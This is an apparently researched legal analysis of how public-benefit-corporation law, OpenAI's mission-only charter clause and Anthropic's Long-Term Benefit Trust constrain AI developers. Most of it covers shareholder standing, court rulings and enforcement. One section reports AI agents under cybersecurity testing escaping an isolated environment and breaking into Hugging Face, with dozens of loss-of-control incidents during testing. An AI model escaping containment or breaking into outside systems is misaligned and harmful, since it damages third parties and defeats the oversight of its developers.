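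This makes an enormous difference at the prices investors now pay for AI companies. Anthropic was worth $965 billion in its last private funding round, in May 2026. It listed on November 19 and began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). OpenAI has not listed. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, put its value at $852 billion and reported that it had filed confidential paperwork for a public offering in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing.

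| Company | Value | Smallest stake that can sue over balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic before listing | $965 billion | About $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic after listing | About $1.5 trillion | $2 million |
| OpenAI Group, unlisted | $852 billion | About $17 billion |

Before the listing, only Anthropic's largest investors and founders could realistically have assembled the 2% stake needed to sue, and they had the most to lose from slowing the company down. At OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is large enough, but most employees and smaller investors could sue only by joining with a very rich investor.

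Many more people can now sue Anthropic's directors. The offering comprised 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), enough for more than 46,000 separate stakes of $2 million, the amount needed to sue. Forty people with $50,000 each could also combine their shares to qualify. A medium-sized pension fund could easily afford a large enough stake, though ClientEarth's 27 shares in Shell would have fallen far short under a similar rule.

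A fund that owns shares across the whole market might have a financial reason to sue. Suppose it has $100 billion, including $1 billion of Anthropic shares, and a hasty release would raise Anthropic's value by 10% but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys a fifth of the fund. The fund would gain $100 million on its Anthropic shares but lose an expected $200 million from the risk of disaster, a net expected loss of about $100 million. In the Meta case, Laster held that directors of an ordinary corporation owe investors no duty to protect their other holdings. At a PBC, the fund could instead argue that the directors had failed to balance the public's interests against profit, even if its own motive was to protect those holdings.

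The lower threshold has drawbacks too. A competitor could buy $2 million of shares, sue to slow Anthropic down and then sell them. Section 327 blocks some of these lawsuits by requiring a shareholder who sues on the company's behalf to have owned shares at the time of the decision she complains about. It also stops a campaign group from buying shares after a dangerous release and then suing over it on the company's behalf.

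Section 367 covers "any" action to enforce the balancing requirement, so on its face it also bars Delaware's attorney general from bringing one unless the state owns enough shares. It would also seem to bar Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from bringing one on its own. The trust elects directors through a single share with no economic rights, which is far less than 2% of the company and could not be sold for $2 million.

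### A student lender short of cash

*Drakes Landing* was the first Delaware ruling on what directors must do when control of a PBC changes hands. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students who want to study in the United States. In January 2025 it was short of money and had to show its lenders a cash balance of at least $17 million by the end of the month.

Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, had lent MPower nearly $109 million and owned about 25% of its shares. The day before the deadline, they offered another $20 million on terms that would let them convert the old debt into shares at $2.04 each, a price later raised to $2.25. At $2.25, the $109 million would convert into about 48 million shares, compared with about 7 million at the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. The two lenders would then own nearly 85% of the company, and another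 shareholder who had owned 10% would be left with about 2%.

MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three directors who had no stake in the deal. The company's lawyer and its chief executive both wanted the shareholders to vote on it, but a director chosen by Tilden Park objected. The committee hired an adviser to look for money on better terms and gave interested parties nine days to respond. A group of shareholders offered to raise $20 million themselves, but the adviser turned them down. Holders of more than half the shares then wrote to the board asking for a vote, but the committee approved the deal on March 28 without one.

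Shareholders who together owned nearly 30% of MPower sued that August. Their stake was far above the 2% threshold, but the deal could have deprived smaller holders of their right to sue. A 9% stake would have shrunk to about 1.8% after the conversion. The board of an unlisted PBC can thus issue enough new shares to dilute its critics below the threshold and prevent them from enforcing the balancing requirement, at least if they wait too long to sue.

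Cook dismissed the case on July 29, 2026, before either side had to produce evidence, and did not let the plaintiffs file a revised complaint.

### Why MPower's directors did not have to get the best price

Under the *Revlon* duty, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware corporation must seek the best price reasonably available to the shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. He said Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

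Cook pointed out that Delaware's judges have described *Revlon* both as a standard of conduct, which requires directors to get the best price, and as a standard of review, under which judges look closely at how directors handled a sale. He argued that the duty to get the best price cannot bind the directors of a PBC, because section 365(a) requires them to weigh other interests against the price. A PBC's board could therefore sell to a careful buyer for less than a reckless one had offered.

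This matters to an AGI developer even if nobody buys the whole company. An unprofitable developer might need emergency money, as MPower did, and the investor with the best offer might want to dismantle its safety team. The directors could then take a worse offer from another investor without breaching a duty to maximise the price.

Cook thought close review might still apply, because a sale of control tempts directors to favour themselves or a friendly buyer even when the company has named a public benefit. Under what he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, a judge might ask whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not have to decide whether this standard applied, because he found that the safe harbor protected the committee anyway.

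### What "informed" might require

The plaintiffs had agreed that the three directors were disinterested, and MPower had received money it badly needed, so nobody could call the deal a waste. The case therefore depended on whether the directors were "informed", a term the statute does not define.

Cook considered two tests for whether directors were informed. Under the lenient one, directors are informed unless they were grossly negligent, and the plaintiffs admitted that they could not show gross negligence. The stricter one requires directors to have made a reasonable effort to inform themselves. Cook reasoned that PBC directors must balance three interests, so a plaintiff trying to show that they were unreasonably uninformed must address all three. The plaintiffs had addressed only the shareholders' financial interest, by complaining that the committee should have searched harder for a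 better deal.

Cook's reasoning could help both the public and a board that neglects safety. If a board studied its finances but never asked about safety, a shareholder could build a complaint on its having ignored two of the three interests. But Cook found that a poor search for money was not enough to defeat the safe harbor, because the plaintiffs alleged no failure on the other two interests. Directors could argue that ignorance about safety is likewise not enough when they fully understood the finances. A later judge could avoid this result by holding that ignorance about any one interest is enough. That would better suit the statute's purpose, since directors cannot balance an interest they know nothing about.

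The plaintiffs argued in a later brief that the committee had done no balancing, and that no record showed otherwise. Cook rejected this argument because the plaintiffs had left it out of their complaint and had offered no facts to support it. He noted that they could have used a shareholder's right to inspect company records before suing, but had not.

Someone suing an AGI developer's directors should avoid that mistake by first asking for the minutes and briefing papers from the meeting at which the board approved a release. She could then check them for any sign that the directors had seen the safety results. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to inspect company records mostly to formal documents like these, so she might never see the emails in which directors said what they really thought. A careful company secretary could also make sure that the minutes always contained a paragraph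 on safety.

### What Cook left open

Cook did not decide which test of "informed" applies when control of a PBC changes hands, because the plaintiffs failed under both. He also left open what happens when directors make no attempt to balance. He wrote that a plaintiff could conceivably plead bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance, but that section 365(c) seemed to prevent damages on that basis if the directors had no conflict of interest. The defendants had not relied on section 365(c), so he did not resolve the point.

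The ruling could matter a great deal to AGI developers' investors because the safe harbor also protected Tilden Park and King Street, which the plaintiffs had sued for helping the directors breach their duties. The safe harbor treats the directors as having met their duties, which leaves no breach for anyone to assist. An exculpation clause would not have protected the two firms, because it only spares directors from paying damages. The safe harbor would presumably also protect an investor that pressed an informed and disinterested board to release a model early.

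Nobody in *Drakes Landing* argued about the students, which is the largest gap in the case. The plaintiffs complained that the deal had made their shares less valuable. Raising the mission might have helped the other side, since a lender that runs out of cash cannot pay students' tuition. The case is therefore good evidence that shareholders will find it hard to hold a PBC's directors liable for lost money. It is much weaker evidence about a shareholder who complains that directors sacrificed the public's interests to make money, because no plaintiff made that claim.

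### The model that other states follow

Most American states that allow a similar kind of company base their law on the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a template promoted by B Lab, the nonprofit behind the "B Corp" label. States have changed some details, but the template differs from Delaware's statute in several ways that would matter to an AGI developer.

| | Delaware PBC | Model legislation |
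|---|---|---|
| What the company must pursue | At least one public benefit of its choice | A general public benefit, plus any specific one it chooses |
| What directors must do | Balance three interests | Consider a longer list, including workers, customers, communities and the environment |
| Duty to the people who benefit | None | None |
| Who can sue | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million if the company is listed | The company itself, a director, holders of 2% of a class of shares or 5% of a parent company, and anyone else the articles or bylaws name |
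| Damages for failing the public | Possible, but hard to obtain | None |
| Vote needed to leave | Ordinary majority, unless the certificate sets a higher one | Two-thirds of each class of shares |

The general public benefit is a material positive impact on society and the environment taken as a whole, which the company must assess against an outside body's standard. A developer could not meet this requirement with good safety research alone, because it would also have to account for the electricity its data centers use and the workers its products replace. This requirement is closer to a duty to humanity than Delaware's rule, but harder to enforce, since almost any company can point to some good it has done.

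Under the model legislation, as in Delaware, directors owe no duty to people merely because they benefit from the company's purpose. The model legislation also bars damages against the company and its directors for failing to create a public benefit. Shareholders who win can obtain only other remedies, such as an order that the board consider an interest it ignored. Barring damages removes most of the financial incentive for opportunistic lawsuits, but it also leaves no money to pay lawyers who might otherwise work for a share of the damages.

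Its rules on who can sue are better for insiders and worse for small investors. A single director can sue without owning any shares, which would help a board member whose colleagues outvoted her on safety. But the 2% threshold for shareholders has no $2 million alternative, so in a company worth $1.5 trillion with one class of shares, they would need to hold $30 billion of stock. The articles can also name other plaintiffs, so founders could give an outsider the right to sue, an option that section 367 of Delaware's statute doesn't offer.

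### Dropping the public benefit

These duties last only as long as the company remains a PBC. Delaware originally required the holders of two-thirds of the shares to approve a change to an ordinary corporation, but the legislature repealed that requirement in 2020. The board can now propose an amendment that removes the public benefit from the certificate, and an ordinary majority of the voting power can approve it. A merger into an ordinary corporation has the same effect.

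The repeal also made it easier to become a PBC. Veeva Systems, a publicly traded software company, converted in 2021. Its shareholders might have been more reluctant if converting back had required two-thirds of the votes. For an AGI developer, however, being able to leave PBC status easily is a serious weakness, because the pressure to leave will be greatest when the public benefit becomes expensive.

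Anthropic's co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026). If an amendment needed only an ordinary majority of those votes, they could approve it without any other investor, though the board would have to propose it first. A certificate can also require a larger majority or someone else's consent.

A developer can give up its benefit status with little public notice, as Musk's xAI did. He founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that, according to Nevada records, xAI had given up the status by May 2024. About three months after that date, Musk sued OpenAI in federal court, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. xAI merged with SpaceX in early 2026 and is now called SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially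 known as SpaceXAI*).

xAI did not need any official's approval to stop promising a public benefit, and its investors had put their money into a business rather than a charity. OpenAI's nonprofit could not have abandoned its mission as easily, because its assets remained tied to a charitable purpose. Two attorneys general examined its restructuring for about a year.

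## Charter clauses that put the mission above profit at OpenAI

The directors of a public benefit corporation may usually choose profit over the public. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation limits that freedom by requiring its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. This clause comes closer to a duty to humanity than the usual requirement to balance profit with other interests. But it covers much less than the agreement it replaced, and nearly everyone inside OpenAI who could enforce it is a director bound by it.

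### The agreement investors signed

From 2019 to October 2025, the nonprofit ran OpenAI's business through a for-profit company, which later became a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners set most of its rules in a contract called an operating agreement. In Delaware, this contract can expand, restrict or remove the fiduciary duties that managers would otherwise owe, so founders have more freedom than they would with a corporation.

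OpenAI used that freedom to put the mission above its investors. It warned investors that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit, and that it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". It also capped their returns and promised any profit above the caps to the nonprofit. When OpenAI proposed replacing the LLC with a PBC, Not For Private Gain, the campaign behind the 2025 open letter, warned that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless its certificate created one.

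### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and no vote on the decision. Some investors considered suing.

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many of the employees had money at stake, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days.

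The New York Times reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. She had a good legal argument, because the operating agreement did not require the board to protect investors' money when doing so would harm the mission. But the board could not use the agreement to force employees to stay and work for it.

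The episode is weaker evidence about safety decisions. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Employees might have reacted differently if the board had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous.

### What the Foundation kept in 2025

In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI Group PBC took over the business and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old and new arrangements.

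| | Before the restructuring | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | On safety and security issues |
| Who manages the business | The nonprofit | OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation appoints |
| Who governs AGI once it exists | The nonprofit | OpenAI Group, subject to the Foundation's powers over safety and appointments |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26% at the start, plus a right to more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years |

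While the Foundation holds OpenAI Group's Class N shares, only it can appoint the Group's directors, and it can remove them by a vote of its own board. Under the California Attorney General's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, the Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company or create other shares that can vote for directors. At an ordinary public benefit corporation, the board and holders of a majority of the voting power could drop its public benefit purpose.

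Investors can remove directors too, though they cannot choose the replacements. According to Not For Private Gain, removal takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three of the nine current directors. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, investors would need about 90% of the remaining votes. Taking over the board this way would be difficult, but the possibility of removal might still discourage directors from decisions that would cost investors a great deal of money.

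The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares whenever its board decides to. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but he cannot veto the change himself and would probably have to ask a court to stop it.

### What the mission-only clause requires

In September 2025, OpenAI promised that the new company's governing documents would ensure that safety decisions "must always be guided by this mission". The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a stricter clause. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, it says that directors deciding safety and security issues "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

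In the earlier example, a medical model could save an expected half a million more lives if the company spent $300 million on monitoring. The directors of an ordinary PBC might face no consequences for refusing. OpenAI Group's directors could not refuse merely to save shareholders $300 million, because the clause bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests in the decision.

Directors could still use the mission to justify the more profitable choice, however. They might argue that the $300 million would do more good if spent on safety research, or that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. Such arguments may be sincere and even correct. But directors who cared only about the share price would make the same arguments, so a court would need emails or minutes to tell the difference.

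The clause's scope is also uncertain. Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue. Releasing a model that can design viruses must be one, but lobbying against a safety law might not be, even though it could affect the mission just as much. However, the memorandum applies the clause to everything members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee do in that role, so the committee could probably bring a doubtful issue under the clause by taking it up.

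Military contracts are another uncertain case. LexBlog contrasts Anthropic, which visibly resisted the US Defense Department's demands in February 2026, with OpenAI, which did not. It attributes the difference to the leaders' convictions rather than to corporate form, since OpenAI had the more elaborate rules. One dispute cannot prove that structure is irrelevant, especially since it is unclear whether OpenAI's directors treated the contract as a safety issue. But it is a reason not to expect the clause to work unless directors want to use it.

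### Whether the clause is valid

The memorandum bases the clause on section 141(a) of Delaware's company law, under which the board manages a corporation's business unless the statute or the certificate provides otherwise. In the Meta case, Laster suggested that founders could use the certificate to redirect directors' duties, but he was discussing an ordinary corporation and left the question open.

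Under Section 365(a), a PBC's directors "shall" balance shareholders' financial interests against the public's, but OpenAI's clause forbids its directors to consider those interests at all on certain issues. An investor who lost money because of a delayed release could argue that a certificate cannot override the statute.

OpenAI Group could plausibly reply that section 141(a) lets the certificate create a separate duty for safety decisions. It could also reply that the clause is itself a form of balancing, in which the company decided in advance that shareholders' financial interests would not count in safety decisions but would count elsewhere. The investors also knew the terms when they bought their shares, which should make a judge reluctant to release them from those terms. These are inferences from the statute, because no court appears to have ruled on the clause.

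### If directors weighed profit anyway

Suppose OpenAI Group's safety team wants two more months to test a model. The directors release it immediately, and their emails show they wanted strong sales before the company listed its shares. That would clearly breach the clause, but it is much less clear who would sue.

The Foundation has the most power. It could replace the Group's directors without going to court, or sue as a shareholder, since it holds far more than the 2% stake that section 367 requires for balancing claims. It could also enforce the contract that gives its Safety and Security Committee a right to approve the Group's safety decisions. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board, so most of them would be deciding whether to sue themselves.

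Either of the other two directors might be able to sue alone, because California lets a single director sue on a charity's behalf, as Debra Turner did at her late partner's foundation. That director could probably accuse the rest of the board of failing to protect the Foundation's mission, but a court would first have to accept that this Californian right applies to the directors of a Delaware nonprofit.

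Whether other shareholders can sue depends largely on whether they must meet the 2% threshold, about $17 billion of shares. Section 367 covers actions to enforce the balancing requirement, whereas these shareholders would be complaining that the directors had considered shareholders' money when they should have ignored it. On the most natural reading, they would not need a 2% stake. An employee with $10,000 of shares could then bring a derivative suit if she had owned them when the board made its decision.

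OpenAI Group would probably answer that the clause is a form of balancing and that the threshold therefore applies. If the plaintiff argues that the clause has nothing to do with balancing, she avoids the threshold but makes it easier for an investor to argue that the clause contradicts section 365(a). If she accepts that it is a form of balancing, the clause is less open to that challenge, but she may not own enough stock to enforce it.

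In a derivative suit, she would also normally have to show that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. As with other claims against a PBC's directors, she would probably gain more from a court order before the release than from damages afterwards.

Directors who knowingly broke the clause might still have to pay for any harm to the company, because deliberately ignoring a duty in the certificate looks like bad faith, which an exculpation clause does not cover. Section 365(c) gives directors some extra protection when they fail to balance competing interests, so they too might benefit from calling the clause a form of balancing.

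### What the attorneys general can enforce

Attorneys general cannot bring a derivative suit for OpenAI Group, because they do not own its shares, but they can supervise the Foundation. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove Group directors who were undermining the mission, or allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. This is probably right in principle, since the power to appoint and remove directors is a valuable charitable asset, but a judge would have to decide how the Foundation should have used that power.

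The memorandum offers California a more direct route. Its parties, the attorney general and the nonprofit, agreed to take disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. If OpenAI Group ignored one of the terms, Bonta could presumably ask the court to order the Foundation to use its control over the Group to correct the breach. The memorandum sets no penalties, so such an order would be the obvious remedy. Delaware has its own agreement with OpenAI, which Jennings would have to enforce separately.

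Most of the remaining terms give California information. Senior executives of the Group must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. The Foundation must also reimburse the office for experts who review major transactions. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training from the Group's compliance chief and outside lawyers on their duties to each board.

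OpenAI Group must also publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as setting out the principles it will use to carry out its mission. This gives the Charter's sentence about a primary fiduciary duty to humanity, and its promise to stop competing with a careful rival, some support in an agreement that California can enforce. But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise is not in the Group's certificate, and argues that it would have to be there to bind the company. A court might hold that OpenAI agreed only to publish its principles and be guided by them, not to obey every sentence.

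Neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore cannot withdraw on its own, but a future attorney general could agree to release the Foundation from its promises. The public could not veto that decision, and nobody outside the agreement has an obvious right to enforce the memorandum. In May 2026 a coalition of more than fifty groups could only urge Bonta to reconsider the deal in light of the evidence from Musk's trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

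### A committee that can halt a release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can act faster than a court. It can order OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even when the company's own safety thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the Group's board but can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

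The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more information had held up other models. Not For Private Gain recounts that he also said nobody had pushed back. This testimony is the best evidence that the arrangement affects what OpenAI does. It would be stronger if OpenAI disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, and what the company changed in the meantime.

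In his testimony, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That fits poorly with an agreement that makes the Foundation responsible for overseeing the PBC's safety decisions. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to this oversight, and the Foundation had not yet appointed a chief executive. Without such staff, part-time directors would struggle to check the work of thousands of engineers.

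Several directors also have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, run financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*. The memorandum requires most of the Group's directors to be independent, but lets the Group's board decide who qualifies.

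The Foundation strengthened the committee on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Because he sits only on the Foundation's board, his appointment met a term of the memorandum about six weeks before the deadline. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

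Christiano's appointment gives the committee someone who takes the danger of AI seriously and has no duty to the Group's shareholders. *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

### Tax forms and a missing report

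Critics have also pointed to changes in how the nonprofit describes its mission on Form 990, the annual tax return that American charities file. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed the wording six times in nine filings. An earlier version referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the latest no longer mentions safety.

The new wording on the tax form does not appear to have changed anyone's legal duties. The nonprofit's purpose comes from its certificate, and the memorandum required that purpose to stay the same through the restructuring. The new wording is also close to the certificate's. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice still described the mission as including the safe development of AGI. Dropping the word may reveal something about OpenAI's priorities, but it would be a poor defence for a director who ignored a safety warning.

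OpenAI's annual reports should be more informative. The memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least every year, whereas an ordinary PBC need only report to its shareholders every two years. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not published its first report by early September 2026. The group expected it soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025, and wanted it to explain when the committee had used its powers and how directors manage their duties to two boards.

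### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

The incident raises a question about the mission-only clause, because deciding how to test a potentially dangerous model is a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests in late June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. After the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests within days. The group rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the clause.

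That cautious rating seems right. A board can consider only the mission and still make a bad decision, and employees can make one without telling the board. Proving a breach of the clause would require knowing what the directors knew and whether they let speed or profit influence them. That information is not public, and there is no public record of whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier warnings.

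The incident also showed that the committee's best-known power, stopping a release, cannot prevent a model from causing harm while OpenAI is still testing it. The committee's authority extends to how OpenAI develops models, but it can only use that authority if someone tells it what is happening. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

### California sues, on other grounds

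On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the incident. A year earlier, he had said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he had won would ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He now alleges that OpenAI's internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

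That is close to an accusation that OpenAI broke the mission-only clause, but Bonta relied on different laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. Its first nine paragraphs, which outline the case, do not mention OpenAI's mission, the memorandum or anyone's fiduciary duties.

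These claims have clear advantages over a charity lawsuit. Bonta has to show that OpenAI misled people or endangered the public, not prove what its directors were thinking or decide what would have been best for humanity. He can also sue OpenAI Group directly instead of going through the Foundation, and could use the same laws against a developer with no charitable mission. Other attorneys general had already taken a similar approach. After the attack, a coalition of them wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026).

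The lawsuit could still produce evidence about the mission. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. If a court agreed, he might have a separate complaint under the memorandum, in which OpenAI promised his office timely information about its operations. Since he reserved all his rights when he signed it, suing over unfair competition now should not prevent him from enforcing the charity's purpose later.

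Bonta quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". The sentence is word for word the same as a statement published by Christiano, a director of the Foundation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that California's lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious.

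Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. Counting every customer OpenAI allegedly misled could produce a far larger sum. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges and to change how it develops and tests its models. A judge could order those changes without ruling on whether any director had been disloyal to humanity.

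## Trustees and independent directors who guard a mission

Most of the people who could enforce OpenAI's mission-only clause are directors bound by it. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by letting trustees who own none of its shares elect most of its board. But someone also has to make sure the trustees do their job, and the only enforcers Anthropic's lawyers have described are the company itself and its larger shareholders.

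### A trust without a beneficiary

Suppose Mia's mother also leaves Tom $50,000 to keep her three old tractors running. The beneficiary principle would traditionally have made this trust void, since repairing one family's tractors is not a charitable purpose. Delaware now allows trusts for non-charitable purposes under section 3556 of title 12 of its Code, and most other states have similar rules.

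Because the trust has no beneficiary, the will can name an enforcer, say a neighbour called Ruth. If Tom sells the tractors and keeps the money, Ruth can sue to make him return it to the trust, but she gets none of it herself. If the will names nobody, a court appoints an enforcer, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review.

The choice of enforcer matters as much as the wording of the purpose. Ruth would enforce it well if she loved tractors. A scrap dealer who hoped to buy the tractors would complain if Tom spent too much on repairs, but not if he let them rust.

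### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 as a Delaware purpose trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has the same purpose as the company, so the trustees must make sure that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests a public benefit corporation has to weigh, including shareholders' financial interests.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold a single share, called Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic raised the necessary $6 billion well before the fallback date of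 May 2027. The board now has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees. Since then, the serving trustees have elected new ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves one year at a time, so that colleagues regularly reconsider the appointment. Trustees hold no Anthropic equity, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them.

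Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is the only original trustee who remains. Paul Christiano, another of the original trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed the other trustees in late October as Bernanke, the national security analyst Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat vacant.

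The trust had also left one of its four board seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, reported that Jay Kreps had resigned in May and that the trustees had not replaced him by October 7. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally had the deciding vote in a tie. The trust therefore went at least four months without the board majority it had the right to elect.

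Even a full set of four directors did not always guarantee control. Under an earlier certificate of incorporation, some decisions could require either 61% of the directors or the approval of a director elected by investors, and four of seven is 57%. The September 2026 certificate no longer had that rule, according to loops, though a private agreement with investors may still have given their director some special powers.

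The trustees cannot run the company themselves. Fried and Reiter found no general veto in the certificate, although Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. They did find a right to five days' notice of certain major transactions, and their comparison with OpenAI also lists a veto over changes to Anthropic's stated public benefit. The trustees could use the notice period to ask their four directors to vote a transaction down, but five days is hardly enough time to replace a director who refuses.

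The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding work whose burden would far outweigh its value.

### Two sets of duties

A director elected by the trust owes the same duties as the other directors of a public benefit corporation, and she owes them to the company and its shareholders, not to the trust. If the trustees urged her to block a release, she would have to decide for herself whether blocking it struck the right balance, though she would know they could replace her.

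| | Trustees | Directors elected by the trust |
|---|---|---|
| What they control | The Class T share | The company's business, together with the other directors |
| What they must do | Use the trust's powers for its purpose | Balance profit, the people affected and the public benefit |
| Who replaces them | Their fellow trustees | The trustees |
| Who can sue them for failing | The company and certain groups of shareholders | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million of the shares |

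Suppose the board releases a model after skipping an important safety test. The directors may have breached their duty to balance, but the trustees took no part in the decision. If the trustees learn what happened and keep the directors in place without asking questions, they may have breached a duty of their own.

That second breach would be hard to prove. Anthropic's trustees could answer that their purpose, unlike the mission of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, includes making money for investors, and that they had weighed the profits from the release against the danger. Fried and Reiter point out that the trustees are never required to ignore investors' interests and could lawfully put those interests first every time.

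### Who can sue the trustees

According to Morley and colleagues, the trust agreement gives the right to enforce it to Anthropic itself and to any group of shareholders that has held a large enough percentage of the company for long enough. They based this on section 3556(c) and did not mention anyone outside the company and its shareholders.

Neither the company nor its shareholders are promising enforcers for humanity. Anthropic's board would normally decide whether the company should sue, and the trustees elect most of that board. Shareholders are more independent of the trustees, but they have a financial interest in the company. They would have an obvious reason to complain if the trustees' directors delayed a release and cost the company $100 billion, but most would be pleased if the same directors approved a dangerous release that earned $100 billion. The Harvard note likewise predicted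 that shareholders would sue trustees who hurt the company but not "lax trustees who permit unsafe but profitable strategies".

A fund that owns shares across the whole market might again be an exception. But it would have to meet the agreement's conditions on size and holding period, so a fund that first bought shares in November's public offering might have to wait.

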